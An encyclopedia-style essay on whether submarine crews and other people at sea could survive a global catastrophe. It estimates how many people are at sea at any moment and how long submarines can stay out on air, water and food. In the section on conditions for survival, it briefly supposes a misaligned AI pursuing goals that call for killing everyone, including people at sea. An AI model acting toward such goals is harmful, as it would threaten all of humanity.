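# Submarine crews and ships at sea as possible survivors of a global catastrophe

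## Why people at sea figure in arguments about human extinction

At any moment, a small part of humanity is at sea. Merchant sailors, fishing crews, cruise passengers and naval personnel spend days to months away from land, and some submarine crews stay submerged for nearly all of that time. People who study global catastrophic risk (the risk of events that could kill a large share of humanity or wreck civilisation) are interested in them because a catastrophe that struck the land might miss them. The questions are whether those at sea would survive a catastrophe that killed everyone on land, and whether their survival would keep the species going.

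An all-male submarine crew that outlived everybody else would delay extinction by only one lifetime, because they could not have children. Novelists wrote about crews surviving a catastrophe well before researchers did. Nevil Shute's *On the Beach* (1957) follows an American submarine crew in Australia as fallout from a nuclear war drifts south. William Brinkley's *The Last Ship* (1988) follows the crew of a US Navy destroyer searching for a habitable place after a nuclear war.

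### Killing most people and killing everyone

For most catastrophes, the people at sea make no difference to whether humanity survives. The world has a little over eight billion people. If 99 per cent of them died, some eighty million would remain, nearly all on land, and a few thousand submariners would add almost nothing to that number. *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) argues for using submarines, but concedes that even a catastrophe that killed 999 people in every thousand would leave millions alive on land.

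The case for caring about small groups of survivors starts from the difference between a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people and one that kills everyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills all of it. He thought most people see the larger gap between peace and the first war, as the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Derek Parfit* recounts. Parfit put the larger gap between the two wars, because survivors of the first could have descendants for as long as the Earth stays habitable. Rendall, in a paper on population ethics, cites one estimate that the second war would be something like a million times worse. The multiple depends on how many future people one expects and how much weight one gives them.

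A reader who gives little weight to future people can reasonably find this argument unimportant. Beckstead (2015) grants in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* that purpose-built shelters would probably cost a great deal per life saved. They look like good value only when one counts the generations that might follow. The case for crews at sea also depends on counting those generations, but navies and shipping companies already pay for the crews for other reasons.

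Crews at sea could also prevent extinction without being the last humans alive, if the survivors on land were so few that they would otherwise die out. Beckstead quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thought that a disaster might leave a population just above or just below the threshold for preserving humanity. If it were just below, a few hundred people coming ashore could raise it above the threshold.

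*Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026), a paper on space settlements, gives the value of a separate population as Pr(E) × q, where E is the irreversible loss of everyone on Earth within some period and q is the probability that the separate group carries on if E happens. In the paper's example, E has a 1 per cent chance over a century and q is 0.9, but the settlement is not ready for the first thirty years, so the risk of total loss falls by 0.63 percentage points instead of 0.90. For ships, let E be the death of everyone on land. Ships are already at sea, so there is no thirty-year wait, but the difficulty is q, the probability that the people aboard carry on after E.

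The catastrophes relevant to q are those severe enough to reach every shelter and every remote island. A submarine crew may have a good chance of surviving a typical nuclear war, but so would some people on land, so basing q on such a war can make it too high. For sailors to be essential to the species, a catastrophe would have to kill even the people in Swiss communal shelters and in New Zealand. Beckstead reports that the Swiss shelters hold four and a half months of food, which is longer than a submarine normally stays submerged. In *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places would best withstand global catastrophes, Jehn and colleagues (2026) found that researchers often pick out large islands such as New Zealand, where the surrounding sea buffers the climate and keeps outsiders away.

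### Refuges and surface independence

*Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) defines a refuge as a place that keeps a small population alive through a catastrophe and enables it to rebuild afterwards. Beckstead reserves the word for places designed for this purpose, and he treats submarines, government bunkers and the homes of isolated peoples as unintentional refuges. The broader sense is more useful for vessels because it covers any place where a group could survive a global catastrophe and start a recovery, whether or not anyone built it for that.

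Baum and colleagues list the qualities of a good refuge, and a missile submarine has some of them, including isolation and secrecy. It scores poorly on self-sufficiency, because it grows no food, and on accessibility, because nobody can reach it once a catastrophe has started. The list also includes a founding population large enough to repopulate the world, along with seeds, tools and libraries. Navies do not choose crews or supplies to meet these needs.

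For Baum and colleagues, the ideal refuge has surface independence, or complete isolation from the Earth's surface, so that its occupants can live for a time without air, water, food or energy from there. It could be underground, underwater or in space, and it would protect its occupants from the catastrophe and from other survivors who might be infected or desperate. Baum and colleagues examined the problems of bunkers and space stations in some detail, but they had little information about refuges in the water. Turchin and Green quote their remark that the design of such refuges had received "virtually no attention".

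A submerged nuclear submarine meets the definition for a while. Its reactor needs no air and runs for years on one load of fuel. The crew use its electricity to make oxygen by splitting water and to desalinate seawater. The sea carries off the reactor's waste heat, which would be a serious problem in a sealed bunker. Food runs out, however, and so do the chemicals that submarines typically use to remove carbon dioxide. Turchin and Green estimate that present military submarines can operate independently of the surface for three to four months.

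A cargo ship cannot operate independently of the surface, even for a day. Its crew breathe outside air, and its fuel and food come from ports. Turchin and Green group ships at sea with Antarctic bases and remote islands as a kind of refuge that lacks surface independence. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* makes the related point that a space station dependent on regular deliveries from Earth can do useful science without being a refuge from a collapse on Earth.

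A crew may not need to meet the gold standard, because the isolation it needs depends on the danger. Fallout or a darkened sky could reach a ship in mid-ocean, but a virus that spreads from person to person could not unless someone carried it aboard. A cargo ship may therefore be isolated enough from such a virus even with no surface independence.

### The vessels

The ballistic-missile submarine, or SSBN, is the vessel that comes up most often in this literature. It is nuclear-powered, carries long-range nuclear missiles, and stays hidden so that its country can strike back even after an attack has destroyed everything at home. American SSBNs operate largely apart from other ships, submarines and aircraft, according to Stefanick (2025). He cautions that anyone planning to protect them must assume that satellites can detect a submarine in port or on the surface. An SSBN is therefore hidden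 only while on patrol, the continuous period between leaving base and returning.

Attack submarines hunt ships and other submarines, gather intelligence and fire conventional weapons. They are smaller than SSBNs and typically have less endurance, which is the longest time a vessel can keep its crew alive and working without resupply. Nuclear-powered attack submarines are called SSNs. Many navies have only diesel-electric boats, which are much poorer candidates because they must regularly draw in air from the surface to run their engines and recharge their batteries. *Peace Under-Sea Siege* (2026), a chart by the campaign group DAWN, lists only six countries that operate SSBNs or SSNs: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France and India.

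Surface warships range from frigates to aircraft carriers. They have disciplined crews, workshops and usually some medical staff, but other navies can find and sink them. In March 2026, for example, the American submarine USS Charlotte sank the Iranian frigate IRIS Dena, according to the Cambridge University Press blog. A few warships have reactors that power them for years, but reactors don't clean the air on deck or add to the food stores.

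Most people at sea are on civilian vessels. Merchant ships, such as container ships, tankers and bulk carriers, have small crews, often of about twenty. A cruise ship carries thousands of passengers and staff. Many of the passengers are elderly, and the ship normally stops at a port every few days. Fishing vessels also have small crews, but they are the only vessels of these three types equipped to catch food in large quantities.

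### Four conditions

For a crew at sea to save the species, four things would have to be true of it:

1. It is away from land and unharmed when the catastrophe starts.
2. Its stores outlast the danger.
3. It escapes anyone or anything that deliberately comes after it.
4. It lands in numbers that can continue.

To count as possible survivors, people at sea must be both far from the catastrophe and unharmed by it. In a pandemic, a ship a thousand miles out can already have the disease aboard, and in a war, a ship can be within range of a weapon meant for someone else.

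The supplies still aboard at the start of the recognised catastrophe must last the crew until it is safe to land somewhere. One clean island is enough, but the crew have to know which island it is, and the people who would normally tell them are dead.

An enemy navy might hunt for survivors at sea, and so might a misaligned AI, an artificial system pursuing goals that its makers did not intend, if those goals called for killing everyone. Many other scenarios, such as an asteroid impact or the spread of a natural virus, involve no pursuit. Even submarines cannot be sure of hiding from a capable pursuer. According to the Nautilus Institute's *Off the Beach*, American attack submarines during the Cold War detected Soviet missile submarines as they entered international waters, and often earlier, and trailed them until they went home. Surface ships and patrol aircraft supported the pursuit.

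The survivors who reach land would have to include enough people of both sexes who are young enough to have children and able to feed them. Geneticists and ecologists use the term "minimum viable population" for the smallest group with a good chance of persisting over many generations. One vessel's crew may be too small, in which case several crews would have to find one another after months without contact.

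A crew has to meet all four conditions, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew had an even chance of meeting each condition once it had met those before it. It would then succeed one time in sixteen, or about 6 per cent. If twenty such crews had independent fates, there would be a 72 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. Their fates would not be independent, though, because submarines of the same class carry similar stores and face the same poisoned coast. If the food runs out too early on one, it probably runs out too early on the rest. The number of vessels at sea therefore matters less than whether they would fail for the same reasons. If all twenty succeeded or failed together, the chance would be back at 6 per cent.

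Turchin and Green regard nuclear submarines as existing refuges that navies could improve cheaply, although they put the chance that such a refuge would save humanity at only 1 to 10 per cent, depending on the event. Beckstead doubts that there are many catastrophes in which any refuge would help. Another worry is that a hostile AI might also kill people at sea. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have studied whether such an AI could cause human extinction.

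### A population that keeps changing

The people at sea are not a fixed group, because crews go out and come back. Turchin and Green describe missile-submarine crews as rotating about every three months. Baum and colleagues want a refuge to be continuously occupied, because nobody knows when the catastrophe will come. The oceans as a whole easily meet this requirement, but a single submarine does not, because it spends long periods in dock.

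How long a crew's food lasts therefore depends heavily on when the catastrophe strikes. If a submarine sails with exactly ninety days of food and disaster comes at a random point in the patrol, the crew have on average forty-five days left, and one time in ten they have nine days or fewer. Real boats may carry a margin, and crews can ration, but it would be wrong to assume that every boat at sea is fully stocked. In a pandemic, having sailed recently is partly a disadvantage, because the crew that left last week has the most food but is also the most likely to have brought the infection aboard. A crew that has been out for two months is probably uninfected but running short of food.

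Crew turnover is a bigger problem in a slow catastrophe. If a danger spread on land for four months before anyone recognised it, and submarines kept to a three-month routine, every crew at sea at the start would have gone home, and crews from the same ports would have replaced them.

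## How many people are at sea at any moment

There is no census of people at sea. The published figures measure other things, such as how many people hold seafaring certificates, how many passengers cruise lines carry in a year, and how many ships a navy has deployed. Turning them into a headcount takes one formula, applied to each group:

people at sea = people employed × share aboard at a given time × share of that time away from port

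A company with 1,000 sailors, 70 per cent of them aboard at any time, and ships that spend half the year at sea has an average of 350 people at sea (1,000 × 0.7 × 0.5). For passengers, the calculation multiplies the average number aboard by the share of the year the ships spend at sea. Most of these factors are uncertain, so each needs a low and a high value, and several of those values are assumptions not based on any published count.

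### Merchant crews

The fullest count of merchant sailors is the *Seafarer Workforce Report* (2026), which two shipowners' bodies, BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping, prepare every five years. It puts the world merchant fleet at 85,148 ships and the supply of seafarers at 2,565,580, counting those who hold certificates under the international convention on training and watchkeeping and are available to work on ships trading internationally.

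A press release from BIMCO (2026) gives the same total as the number who "currently serve the fleet". This counts the whole workforce, including people at home on leave, so it is higher than the number aboard at any moment. Divided among 85,148 ships, it comes to thirty people a ship, while many cargo ships sail with about twenty.

Other counts of the workforce are lower. The 2021 edition of the same report gave a figure of 1,892,720 seafarers. The head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates shipping, uses a figure of 1.8 million, which the shipping news outlet Riviera (2026) says may be conservative. Cyprus Mail's *Global fleet under pressure as seafarers leave in rising numbers* (2025) cites a Lloyd's Register Foundation figure of 1.9 million seafarers on 112,500 ships. These sources differ on the number of both ships and people, probably because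 they use different minimum vessel sizes.

The increase since 2021 may be overstated. Estimated demand for seafarers rose by 35 per cent in five years while the number of ships rose by 14 per cent, which would mean an increase from about 25 seafarers per ship to 30. BIMCO and the International Chamber of Shipping attribute the rise to a larger fleet and the recovery from COVID-19, but they also refined their estimation methods between the two editions, which may explain some of it. A fair range for the workforce is therefore 1.8 million to 2.55 million, the upper figure being the report's estimate of demand.

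Cruise ship crews have to be subtracted from this total because these ships work so differently from cargo ships. Cruise ships account for 14.0 per cent of the 1,088,080 officers the industry needs, or about 152,000, and 22.5 per cent of the 1,459,710 ratings (sailors who are not officers), or about 328,000. That is roughly 481,000 people, nearly a fifth of the demand, which leaves some 2.07 million for all other merchant ships. If the same share holds for the IMO's lower figure, 340,000 people work on cruise ships and 1.46 million on other ships.

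The number of them aboard at any one time is harder to find. ISWAN's *Global shipping fleet sound horns on labour day to raise alarm* (2020), a notice from a seafarers' welfare charity, quotes the Chamber's secretary general as saying that 1.2 million seafarers were aboard 65,000 ships. The notice also mentions 1.6 million maritime staff, which would put 75 per cent of them aboard, but it is loosely worded and elsewhere puts all 1.6 million at sea. Crew changes had also nearly stopped for two months by then, so some people who would normally have gone home were still aboard.

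A reasonable high value for the share of sailors aboard at any moment is 75 per cent, which assumes nine months of work followed by three months off. The low value of 60 per cent assumes three months aboard followed by two at home.

The high value passes a rough check. Dividing three-quarters of 2.07 million people among the roughly 84,700 merchant ships that do not carry cruise passengers gives about 18 people per ship. The secretary general's figures also give about 18.

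IMO (2020) used the tracking signals that ships broadcast to estimate how many days ships of each type and size spent at sea, on average, in 2018. The largest bulk carriers spent 258 days at sea and the smallest oil tankers 135. The average for bulk carriers, container ships, general cargo ships and the three main kinds of tanker, weighted by the number of ships in each size class, is about 195 days, or 53 per cent of the year.

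That share has probably fallen since. *Transition Trends* (Smith and Francis, 2024) extended the IMO's method to 2022 and found that ships in many parts of the market were spending more time at berth and less at sea. For several classes of large container ship, days at sea fell by around 10 per cent. A similar fall across the whole fleet would lower the average to 48 per cent.

Whether a ship waiting at anchor counts as away from port depends partly on the definition. India Shipping News' *Waiting time in port represents major inefficiency and GHG savings opportunity* reports research by University College London and the consultancy UMAS that found ships spend 15 to 22 days a year anchored outside ports, waiting for a berth. If no boats come alongside, the crew of an anchored ship may be as isolated from an infection ashore as a crew in mid-ocean, but they are much closer to whatever happens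 to the port. Counting those days as time away from port raises the high value to about 60 per cent.

The three factors now give a range for merchant crews other than those on cruise ships:

- Low: 1.46 million × 0.60 × 0.48 = about 420,000
- High: 2.07 million × 0.75 × 0.60 = about 930,000

The totals here include crews in dangerous waters whenever their ships are away from the quay. War has trapped more than 10,000 seafarers in the Middle East Gulf since 28 February 2026, according to Riviera, and the IMO has counted at least fourteen killed while working on merchant ships there.

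### Cruise ships and ferries

Cruise passenger numbers are well recorded. The *2025 Global Market Report* (2026) from CLIA, the cruise lines' trade association, counts 37.3 million ocean passengers in 2025, on cruises averaging 7.0 days. That is about 715,000 passengers aboard on an average day (37.3 million × 7.0 / 365).

Oxford Economics' *Global Cruise Surge Fueled by Value & Destinations* (2026) forecasts that cruise lines will offer about 260 million passenger days in 2026, or 712,000 places a day. This figure counts places on offer rather than passengers, so it is weaker confirmation than it looks. *2026 Cruise Industry Update* (McKee, 2026) lists 474 ships with 776,384 berths, which sets an upper limit on passengers.

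Cruise ships in service stop often at ports, so not all of these people are at sea at any moment. The IMO's figures for cruise ships above 60,000 gross tons range from 236 to 256 days at sea a year, or roughly 65 to 70 per cent. Smaller ships spend less time at sea but carry few of the passengers. Applying those percentages to 712,000 and 776,000 people gives between 460,000 and 540,000 passengers at sea.

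Applying the same percentages to the workforce figures above gives 130,000 to 250,000 cruise crew. The true number is probably in the upper part of that range, because the low end would mean only one crew member aboard for every four berths, and big cruise ships usually have more than that.

The number of people on ferries is mostly a guess. The IMO's table has about 740 large ferries (5,000 gross tons and over) that carry both vehicles and passengers. They averaged 190 days at sea in the year, so about 385 would be under way at any moment. If each carries 200 to 1,000 passengers, that is 77,000 to 385,000 people. The table also has nearly 2,900 smaller ferries with registered identification numbers. If 45 per cent of those are sailing with 50 to 150 passengers each, the total for both groups is roughly 150,000 to 600,000. Thousands of small craft without such numbers would add more, but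 almost all of their passengers will be ashore within hours.

### Fishers and offshore workers

Fishers could outnumber everyone else at sea, depending on which fishers are counted. The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), the UN agency that tracks fisheries, counts tens of millions of people who catch fish for a living, but many of them work only part of the year, or on lakes and rivers. If 10 to 30 million people fish at sea and 10 to 20 per cent of them are afloat at a given moment, that would be one to six million people.

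Nearly all of them are in small boats that left a beach or harbour that morning and will return the same day. They carry little food and spent the previous night among other people. In a catastrophe they would be in much the same position as the coastal population, so the totals below exclude them.

The relevant fishers are those on vessels that stay out for weeks. Fuel use can give a rough estimate of their number. The IMO has two estimates of the fuel that fishing vessels burn: 5.85 million tonnes for 2017, based on sales statistics, and 12.86 million tonnes for 2018, based on ship tracking. That is 16,000 to 35,000 tonnes a day.

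This calculation assumes that an ocean-going fishing vessel burns a tenth of a tonne of fuel per person per day, or 2.5 tonnes for a crew of twenty-five. At that rate, such vessels have 80,000 people at sea if they use half the fuel in the lower estimate, and 350,000 if they use all the fuel in the higher one. The method is crude because trawlers, which drag heavy nets, burn much more fuel per person than boats that fish with lines, so a fleet with more trawlers would have fewer people for the same fuel.

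This estimate assumes that another 100,000 to 200,000 people are on oil and gas platforms worldwide at any time. The formula's last factor is one for this group because a platform never goes to port. These people are poor candidates for survival because a fixed platform cannot move away from fallout or towards food, and helicopters and supply boats bring new people every few days.

### Surface warships

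Among naval vessels, the United States Navy's surface ships have the best-documented movements. USNI News' *Fleet and Marine Tracker* (2022) lists 292 ships in the American fleet on 21 November 2022, of which 106 were deployed. Deployed ships can be in port, and only 46 of the 106 were under way. Another 16 were under way near their home ports, so 62 ships, or 21 per cent of the fleet, were at sea.

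The share of ships under way varies widely. A week later, just after Thanksgiving, USNI News counted 43 ships under way, or 15 per cent. A chart from the U.S. Navy (2024) for 25 November 2024, also in Thanksgiving week, showed 49 of 295. On 30 June 2025, the count was 86 of 293, or 29 per cent.

These counts cover the whole "battle force", which includes submarines and supply ships with largely civilian crews. Aircraft carriers, with thousands aboard, raise the average crew well above a destroyer's. If the average is 350, a fleet of 290 ships would have about 100,000 people, and with 15 to 29 per cent of ships under way, 15,000 to 29,000 of them would be at sea.

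Other navies are harder to estimate. If they have 300,000 to 500,000 people assigned to surface ships and 10 to 20 per cent of them are at sea, they add 30,000 to 100,000, for a world total of about 45,000 to 130,000. The assumed share at sea is low because most of these fleets work close to home.

### Submarines

Turchin and Green contradict themselves on how many submarines are at sea. In their text, they guess that about half of the world's nuclear submarines, or 35 to 70 boats, are at sea at any time, but their table of refuge projects lists only ten, with about 1,000 people aboard in total. At roughly a hundred people per boat, the estimate in the text would mean 3,500 to 7,000 people.

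Their count of the fleets is also out of date. They listed 75 nuclear submarines for the United States, 45 for Russia, 13 for the United Kingdom, and 10 each for France and China. These add up to 153, slightly more than their own world total of 130 to 150. They noted that many of the Russian submarines were awaiting major repairs. They also classed all 18 American Ohio-class submarines as ballistic missile submarines (SSBNs), although four carry cruise missiles instead.

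A better estimate treats each country separately, and SSBNs separately from other submarines. The United States has 14 SSBNs. Each has two crews, so it can return to sea while one crew rests, and it is reasonable to assume that six to ten are at sea at once. The United States also has about fifty other nuclear submarines. If they are at sea as often as the American fleet as a whole, between 15 and 29 per cent of the time, they add eight to fifteen, for an American total of 14 to 25.

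Britain and France each aim to keep at least one SSBN at sea at all times, so the minimum for each is one. The numbers at sea for Russia, China and India are rougher guesses. The fleet sizes in the table are rounded estimates, and the crew sizes are assumed averages across large and small boats.

| Country | Nuclear submarines | At sea | Crew per boat | People at sea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | about 65 | 14–25 | 140 | 1,960–3,500 |
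| Russia | about 30 | 3–8 | 90 | 270–720 |
| China | about 15 | 2–5 | 100 | 200–500 |
| United Kingdom | about 10 | 1–3 | 120 | 120–360 |
| France | about 10 | 1–4 | 90 | 90–360 |
| India | 2 or 3 | 0–1 | 100 | 0–100 |
| Total | about 130 | 21–46 | | 2,640–5,540 |

The total of 21 to 46 boats overlaps the lower half of the range in Turchin and Green's text. Their figure of ten is too low for all nuclear submarines, though reasonable for SSBNs alone. Well over half of the people in the table are American, so an error in the estimate for the United States Navy would change the headcount more than an error in the estimates for all other navies combined.

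Diesel-electric submarines add a little to the total. If there are about 300 worldwide, with 10 to 15 per cent at sea and 35 to 55 people in each, roughly 1,000 to 2,500 people are at sea in them.

### Totals, and the people more than two weeks out

In a pandemic, a crew that recently left port may be carrying the infection, so the total number of people at sea is less useful than the number whose vessel has not touched land for some time. Two weeks is a convenient cut-off because many infections become apparent within that time, although a slower disease would need a longer one.

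No source gives that number directly, but it depends on the length of a passage. On a passage of *L* days, where *L* is more than 14, a ship has been at sea for more than two weeks during (*L* − 14)/*L* of the passage. That share is 30 per cent for a twenty-day passage and 65 per cent for a forty-day passage, which is about the time a large bulk carrier needs to get from Brazil to China at the 11 to 12 knots that the IMO records. Passages of two weeks or less contribute nothing, which excludes most container ships, since they stop often and cross even the Pacific in about two weeks.

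Larger bulk carriers, oil tankers and gas carriers are the ships most likely to make long passages. Based on the IMO's figures for ship numbers and days at sea, about 4,460 of these ships were under way on an average day in 2018. If each carries 20 to 25 people, and 30 to 65 per cent of the ships have been at sea for more than two weeks, then 27,000 to 72,000 people have been at sea that long. The true number could be lower because some of these ships make shorter trips, or higher because the fleet has grown since 2018 and smaller bulk carriers also cross oceans. A range of 25,000 to 100,000 is therefore safer.

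For the other groups the shares are assumptions:

- Half of the fishers on long trips are past two weeks.
- For surface warships it is 20 to 40 per cent, because they visit ports during a deployment.
- For nuclear submarines it is 60 to 84 per cent. The upper figure is what a ninety-day patrol gives, since 76 of its days come after the fourteenth.
- For diesel-electric boats it is 30 to 40 per cent.

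Cruise ships and ferries count as zero because they call at ports too often. Even on long ocean crossings, cruise ships seldom go two weeks without a stop, and CLIA counted only about 430,000 passengers on transatlantic and world cruises in 2025. Platforms also count as zero because a worker who has been there for three weeks may be alongside someone who arrived by helicopter that morning.

| Group | At sea, low | At sea, high | Over two weeks out, low | Over two weeks out, high |
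|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant crews, except cruise ships | 420,000 | 930,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 |
| Cruise crews | 130,000 | 250,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Cruise passengers | 460,000 | 540,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Ferry passengers | 150,000 | 600,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Fishers on long trips | 80,000 | 350,000 | 40,000 | 175,000 |
| Offshore platform workers | 100,000 | 200,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Surface navies | 45,000 | 130,000 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
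| Nuclear submarines | 2,600 | 5,500 | 1,600 | 4,700 |
| Diesel-electric submarines | 1,000 | 2,500 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total (rounded) | 1.4 million | 3.0 million | 77,000 | 330,000 |
| Share of 8.2 billion people | 0.017% | 0.037% | 0.0009% | 0.004% |

At any moment, between one in 5,900 and one in 2,700 people are at sea, but only between one in 107,000 and one in 25,000 have been out for more than two weeks. These ranges are somewhat too wide, because adding up all the low values assumes that every guess is too high at once. The most uncertain figure in the two-week columns is the number of fishers, which is based on the fuel calculation and could easily be off by a factor of two.

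Submariners make up about one in 380 of the people at sea and probably no more than a few per cent of those who have been out for over two weeks. A pandemic planner looking for the largest numbers of people would look to bulk carriers and distant fishing grounds. Submariners' share rises if the cut-off is later. With a four-week cut-off, a twenty-day passage no longer counts, and the share of a forty-day passage that falls after the cut-off drops from 65 to 30 per cent, while for a ninety-day patrol it is still 69 per cent.

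The totals also describe an ordinary day, and they would start to change as soon as people on land recognised the danger. Smith and Francis found that demand for cruises more than halved in 2020 and 2021, during COVID-19, so most of the passengers in the table would have been at home. But travel restrictions stopped merchant crews from leaving their ships, which raised the number of seafarers due for relief from 100,000 to 150,000 by the spring of 2020, according to ISWAN.

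## How long submarines stay out and what brings them back

A nuclear submarine usually goes home because its patrol is scheduled to end or its food is running low. Its crew can make electricity, oxygen and fresh water for much longer than a normal patrol lasts. How long they could stay out in an emergency therefore depends mostly on the supplies they loaded before sailing, and then on how long the machinery runs without dockyard maintenance.

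### Missile submarines

The US Navy's Ohio-class SSBNs average 77 days at sea followed by 35 days in port, where one crew hands the boat over to the other. Some patrols last much longer. USS Pennsylvania stayed out for 140 days in 2014, which was then the longest patrol by an Ohio-class boat. French SSBNs typically go out for about ten weeks.

Russia and China don't publish how long their patrols last. Soviet missile submarines commonly went out for two to three months, which is a reasonable guess for Russian ones today. The same guess is much less reliable for Chinese submarines, because China has sent SSBNs on regular patrols only since about the mid-2010s.

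Turchin and Green wrote in 2017 that no submarine was known to have stayed under water for longer than three months. That figure was already too low, because the British attack submarine HMS Warspite had spent 111 days submerged in 1982 and 1983, and USS Pennsylvania had made its long patrol in 2014. British missile submarines have since made patrols much longer than either.

### The British record

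Britain has four Vanguard-class SSBNs and has kept at least one missile submarine at sea since 1969. The earlier Resolution class rarely spent more than 60 to 70 days submerged at a time, according to Estado de Minas' *Submarino nuclear britânico HMS Vengeance volta à base na Escócia* (2026). Patrols had lengthened by the late 2010s. Zane Utley, a former submarine chef, says in Forces News' *Are record-breaking patrols pushing Royal Navy submarine crews to breaking point?* that when he joined the navy in 2016, people told him to expect patrols of a hundred days or more. HMS Vengeance came back from a 131-day patrol in about 2018, and his own crew then took the boat out for 142 days.

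The longest patrols reported since then are these:

| Return | Submarine | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | HMS Vigilant | 195 |
| 2024 | HMS Vengeance | 201 |
| March 2025 | HMS Vanguard | 204 |
| October 2025 | Not named | 203 |
| April 2026 | HMS Vanguard | 205 |
| November 2026 | HMS Vengeance | 217 |

None of these lengths is official. When the Royal Navy announced the April 2026 return, it gave the size of the crew, 140, but not the number of days. Fakti's *British Submarine Carrying Trident Missiles Sets Record* explains that analysts counted the latest patrol from 12 April, when HMS Vengeance was seen leaving its base at Faslane in Scotland, to its return on 15 November. Such counts can be a day or two out, and reporters do not always include the same patrols. Defence Industry Europe's *HMS Vanguard completes longest strategic deterrent patrol in Royal Navy history* reports that the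 204-day patrol beat a record of 195 days, which leaves out the 201-day patrol in between. But these errors are small compared with the trend towards longer patrols. CND, a British group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, counted the April 2026 patrol as the ninth in a row to last more than five months, and HMS Vengeance's patrol was the tenth.

The cause is a shortage of working submarines. HMS Vanguard's refit overran by four years and delayed the work on HMS Victorious, according to the UK Defence Journal, which also cites a shortage of nuclear-qualified engineers. Victorious has been in overhaul since 2023, leaving three boats to share the patrols, and any of them can break down.

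Losing one boat from the rotation can make the others' patrols much longer. Suppose each submarine needs 200 days in port between patrols and one must always be at sea. Three boats can manage this with patrols of 100 days, because each is in port while the other two take their turns. Two boats need patrols of 200 days. HMS Vanguard's movements look like the two-boat case. It came home on 17 March 2025, and if it returned from its next patrol on 18 April 2026 after 205 days, it must have sailed around 25 September 2025. That would leave about 192 days in port between two patrols of more than 200 days.

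The latest record, set by HMS Vengeance, was partly an accident. The boat due to relieve it developed a fault and had to return to Faslane for help, which added at least a week to the patrol, according to *This Is What Submarine HMS Vengeance Looks Like* (Altman and Newdick, 2026). So the crew either carried at least a week's more food than the original plan required or stretched what they had.

If a catastrophe had happened on the 200th day, the crew of HMS Vengeance would have had only about ten days of planned meals left, plus any reserve they carried. The record is better evidence about the equipment than about food, since it suggests that a submarine nearly thirty years old can supply 140 people with air, water and power for seven months.

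### Attack submarines and diesel-electric boats

Nuclear-powered attack submarines can be away from home for longer than missile submarines, but they stop at ports on the way. *Royal Navy submarine returns from longest patrol* (2013), a British government news story, describes a 335-day deployment by HMS Trenchant, including 267 days east of Suez. The submarine was underwater for 4,700 hours, or about 196 days, 58 per cent of the deployment.

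Only seven of the 170 people assigned to HMS Trenchant were aboard for the whole deployment, and at least 40 were at home at any time. Its chefs cooked 103,350 meals, enough to feed 130 people three times a day for 265 days. Attack submarines usually carry about three months of food, so HMS Trenchant probably had to restock at least twice.

HMS Audacious, a newer attack submarine, was away from its base for 363 days, mostly in the Mediterranean. The Royal Navy (2023) mentions planned maintenance and crew changes during that time. Deployments this long depend on friendly ports with food, engineers and an airport. Without such ports, an attack submarine has at most about three months of normal meals, and less if it last restocked weeks ago.

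Diesel-electric submarines face more limits than nuclear submarines and reach them sooner. Under water they run on batteries, which last a few days at low speed and only hours at high speed. To recharge them, the crew run the diesel engines near the surface, drawing in air through a tube called a snorkel. Some newer boats also carry stored oxygen for engines or fuel cells that work without outside air. With these, they can typically stay submerged for two or three weeks before needing the snorkel again.

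Diesel fuel and food limit a typical boat's whole trip to about six to ten weeks. A crew with nowhere to go could make the fuel last longer by drifting on the surface and running an engine only to charge the batteries. They would then live much like the crew of a small surface ship, breathing outside air and burning fuel they could not replace.

### Air, water and power

A nuclear submarine's life-support systems depend on its reactor, which heats water to make steam that drives the propeller and the electrical generators. Turchin and Green say an Ohio-class reactor can run for 15 to 20 years between refuellings, although its exact performance is secret. The next American class, the Columbia, should need no refuelling during its service life.

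The crew make oxygen by purifying seawater and splitting it with an electric current. They pump the hydrogen overboard and release the oxygen into the boat. A person uses about 0.84 kg of oxygen a day, so 140 people need about 118 kg, which takes around 130 litres of water to make. Splitting that much water each day requires about 30 kilowatts of continuous power at typical efficiencies, a tiny fraction of what the reactor produces.

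As a backup, submarines carry oxygen candles, canisters of a chemical that gives off oxygen when it burns. The crew cannot make more of them, and they can explode, as one did aboard HMS Tireless in 2007, killing two sailors.

The crew make fresh water from seawater, either by boiling it and condensing the steam or by forcing it through membranes that hold back the salt. Seawater is unlimited, but membranes, pumps and valves wear out.

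Carbon dioxide is the more urgent problem if the equipment fails. Each person breathes out about a kilogram of it a day. In a submarine with 140 people and an assumed 6,000 cubic metres of air, its concentration would rise by about 1.3 percentage points a day. After two to three days it would pass 3 per cent, enough to cause headaches and laboured breathing. The crew would have to repair the equipment, use their emergency chemicals or let in outside air.

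Turchin and Green object that several years' supply of absorbing chemicals would take up precious space. This is true of lithium hydroxide, a common emergency absorber. About 1.1 kg of it absorbs a kilogram of carbon dioxide, so a crew of 155 would need roughly 310 tonnes for five years.

However, nuclear submarines mainly rely on machines in which a liquid called an amine absorbs carbon dioxide when cool and releases it when heated. The crew then pump the gas overboard and reuse the liquid. The amine slowly breaks down and needs topping up, but in far smaller quantities. Carbon dioxide is therefore less of an obstacle to a long stay than Turchin and Green suggest, as long as the machines keep working.

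| Need | Main source on board | What runs out or wears out |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Reactor | Reactor fuel, after many years |
| Oxygen | Splitting purified seawater | Electrical cells and pumps; backup candles |
| Fresh water | Distilling or filtering seawater | Membranes, pumps and valves |
| Carbon dioxide removal | Reusable amine | Amine, slowly; backup lithium hydroxide |
| Food | Stores loaded in port | Food, within months |
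| Medical treatment | Drugs and equipment loaded in port | Drugs, dressings and anaesthetics |
| Repairs | Spare parts and a small workshop | Spare parts |

### Food

The basic calculation for food is simple:

days = stores ÷ (crew × daily use per person)

Halving the crew or the ration doubles how long the food lasts. A submarine with 90 days of normal meals could feed its crew for 150 days if everyone ate 60 per cent of the usual amount.

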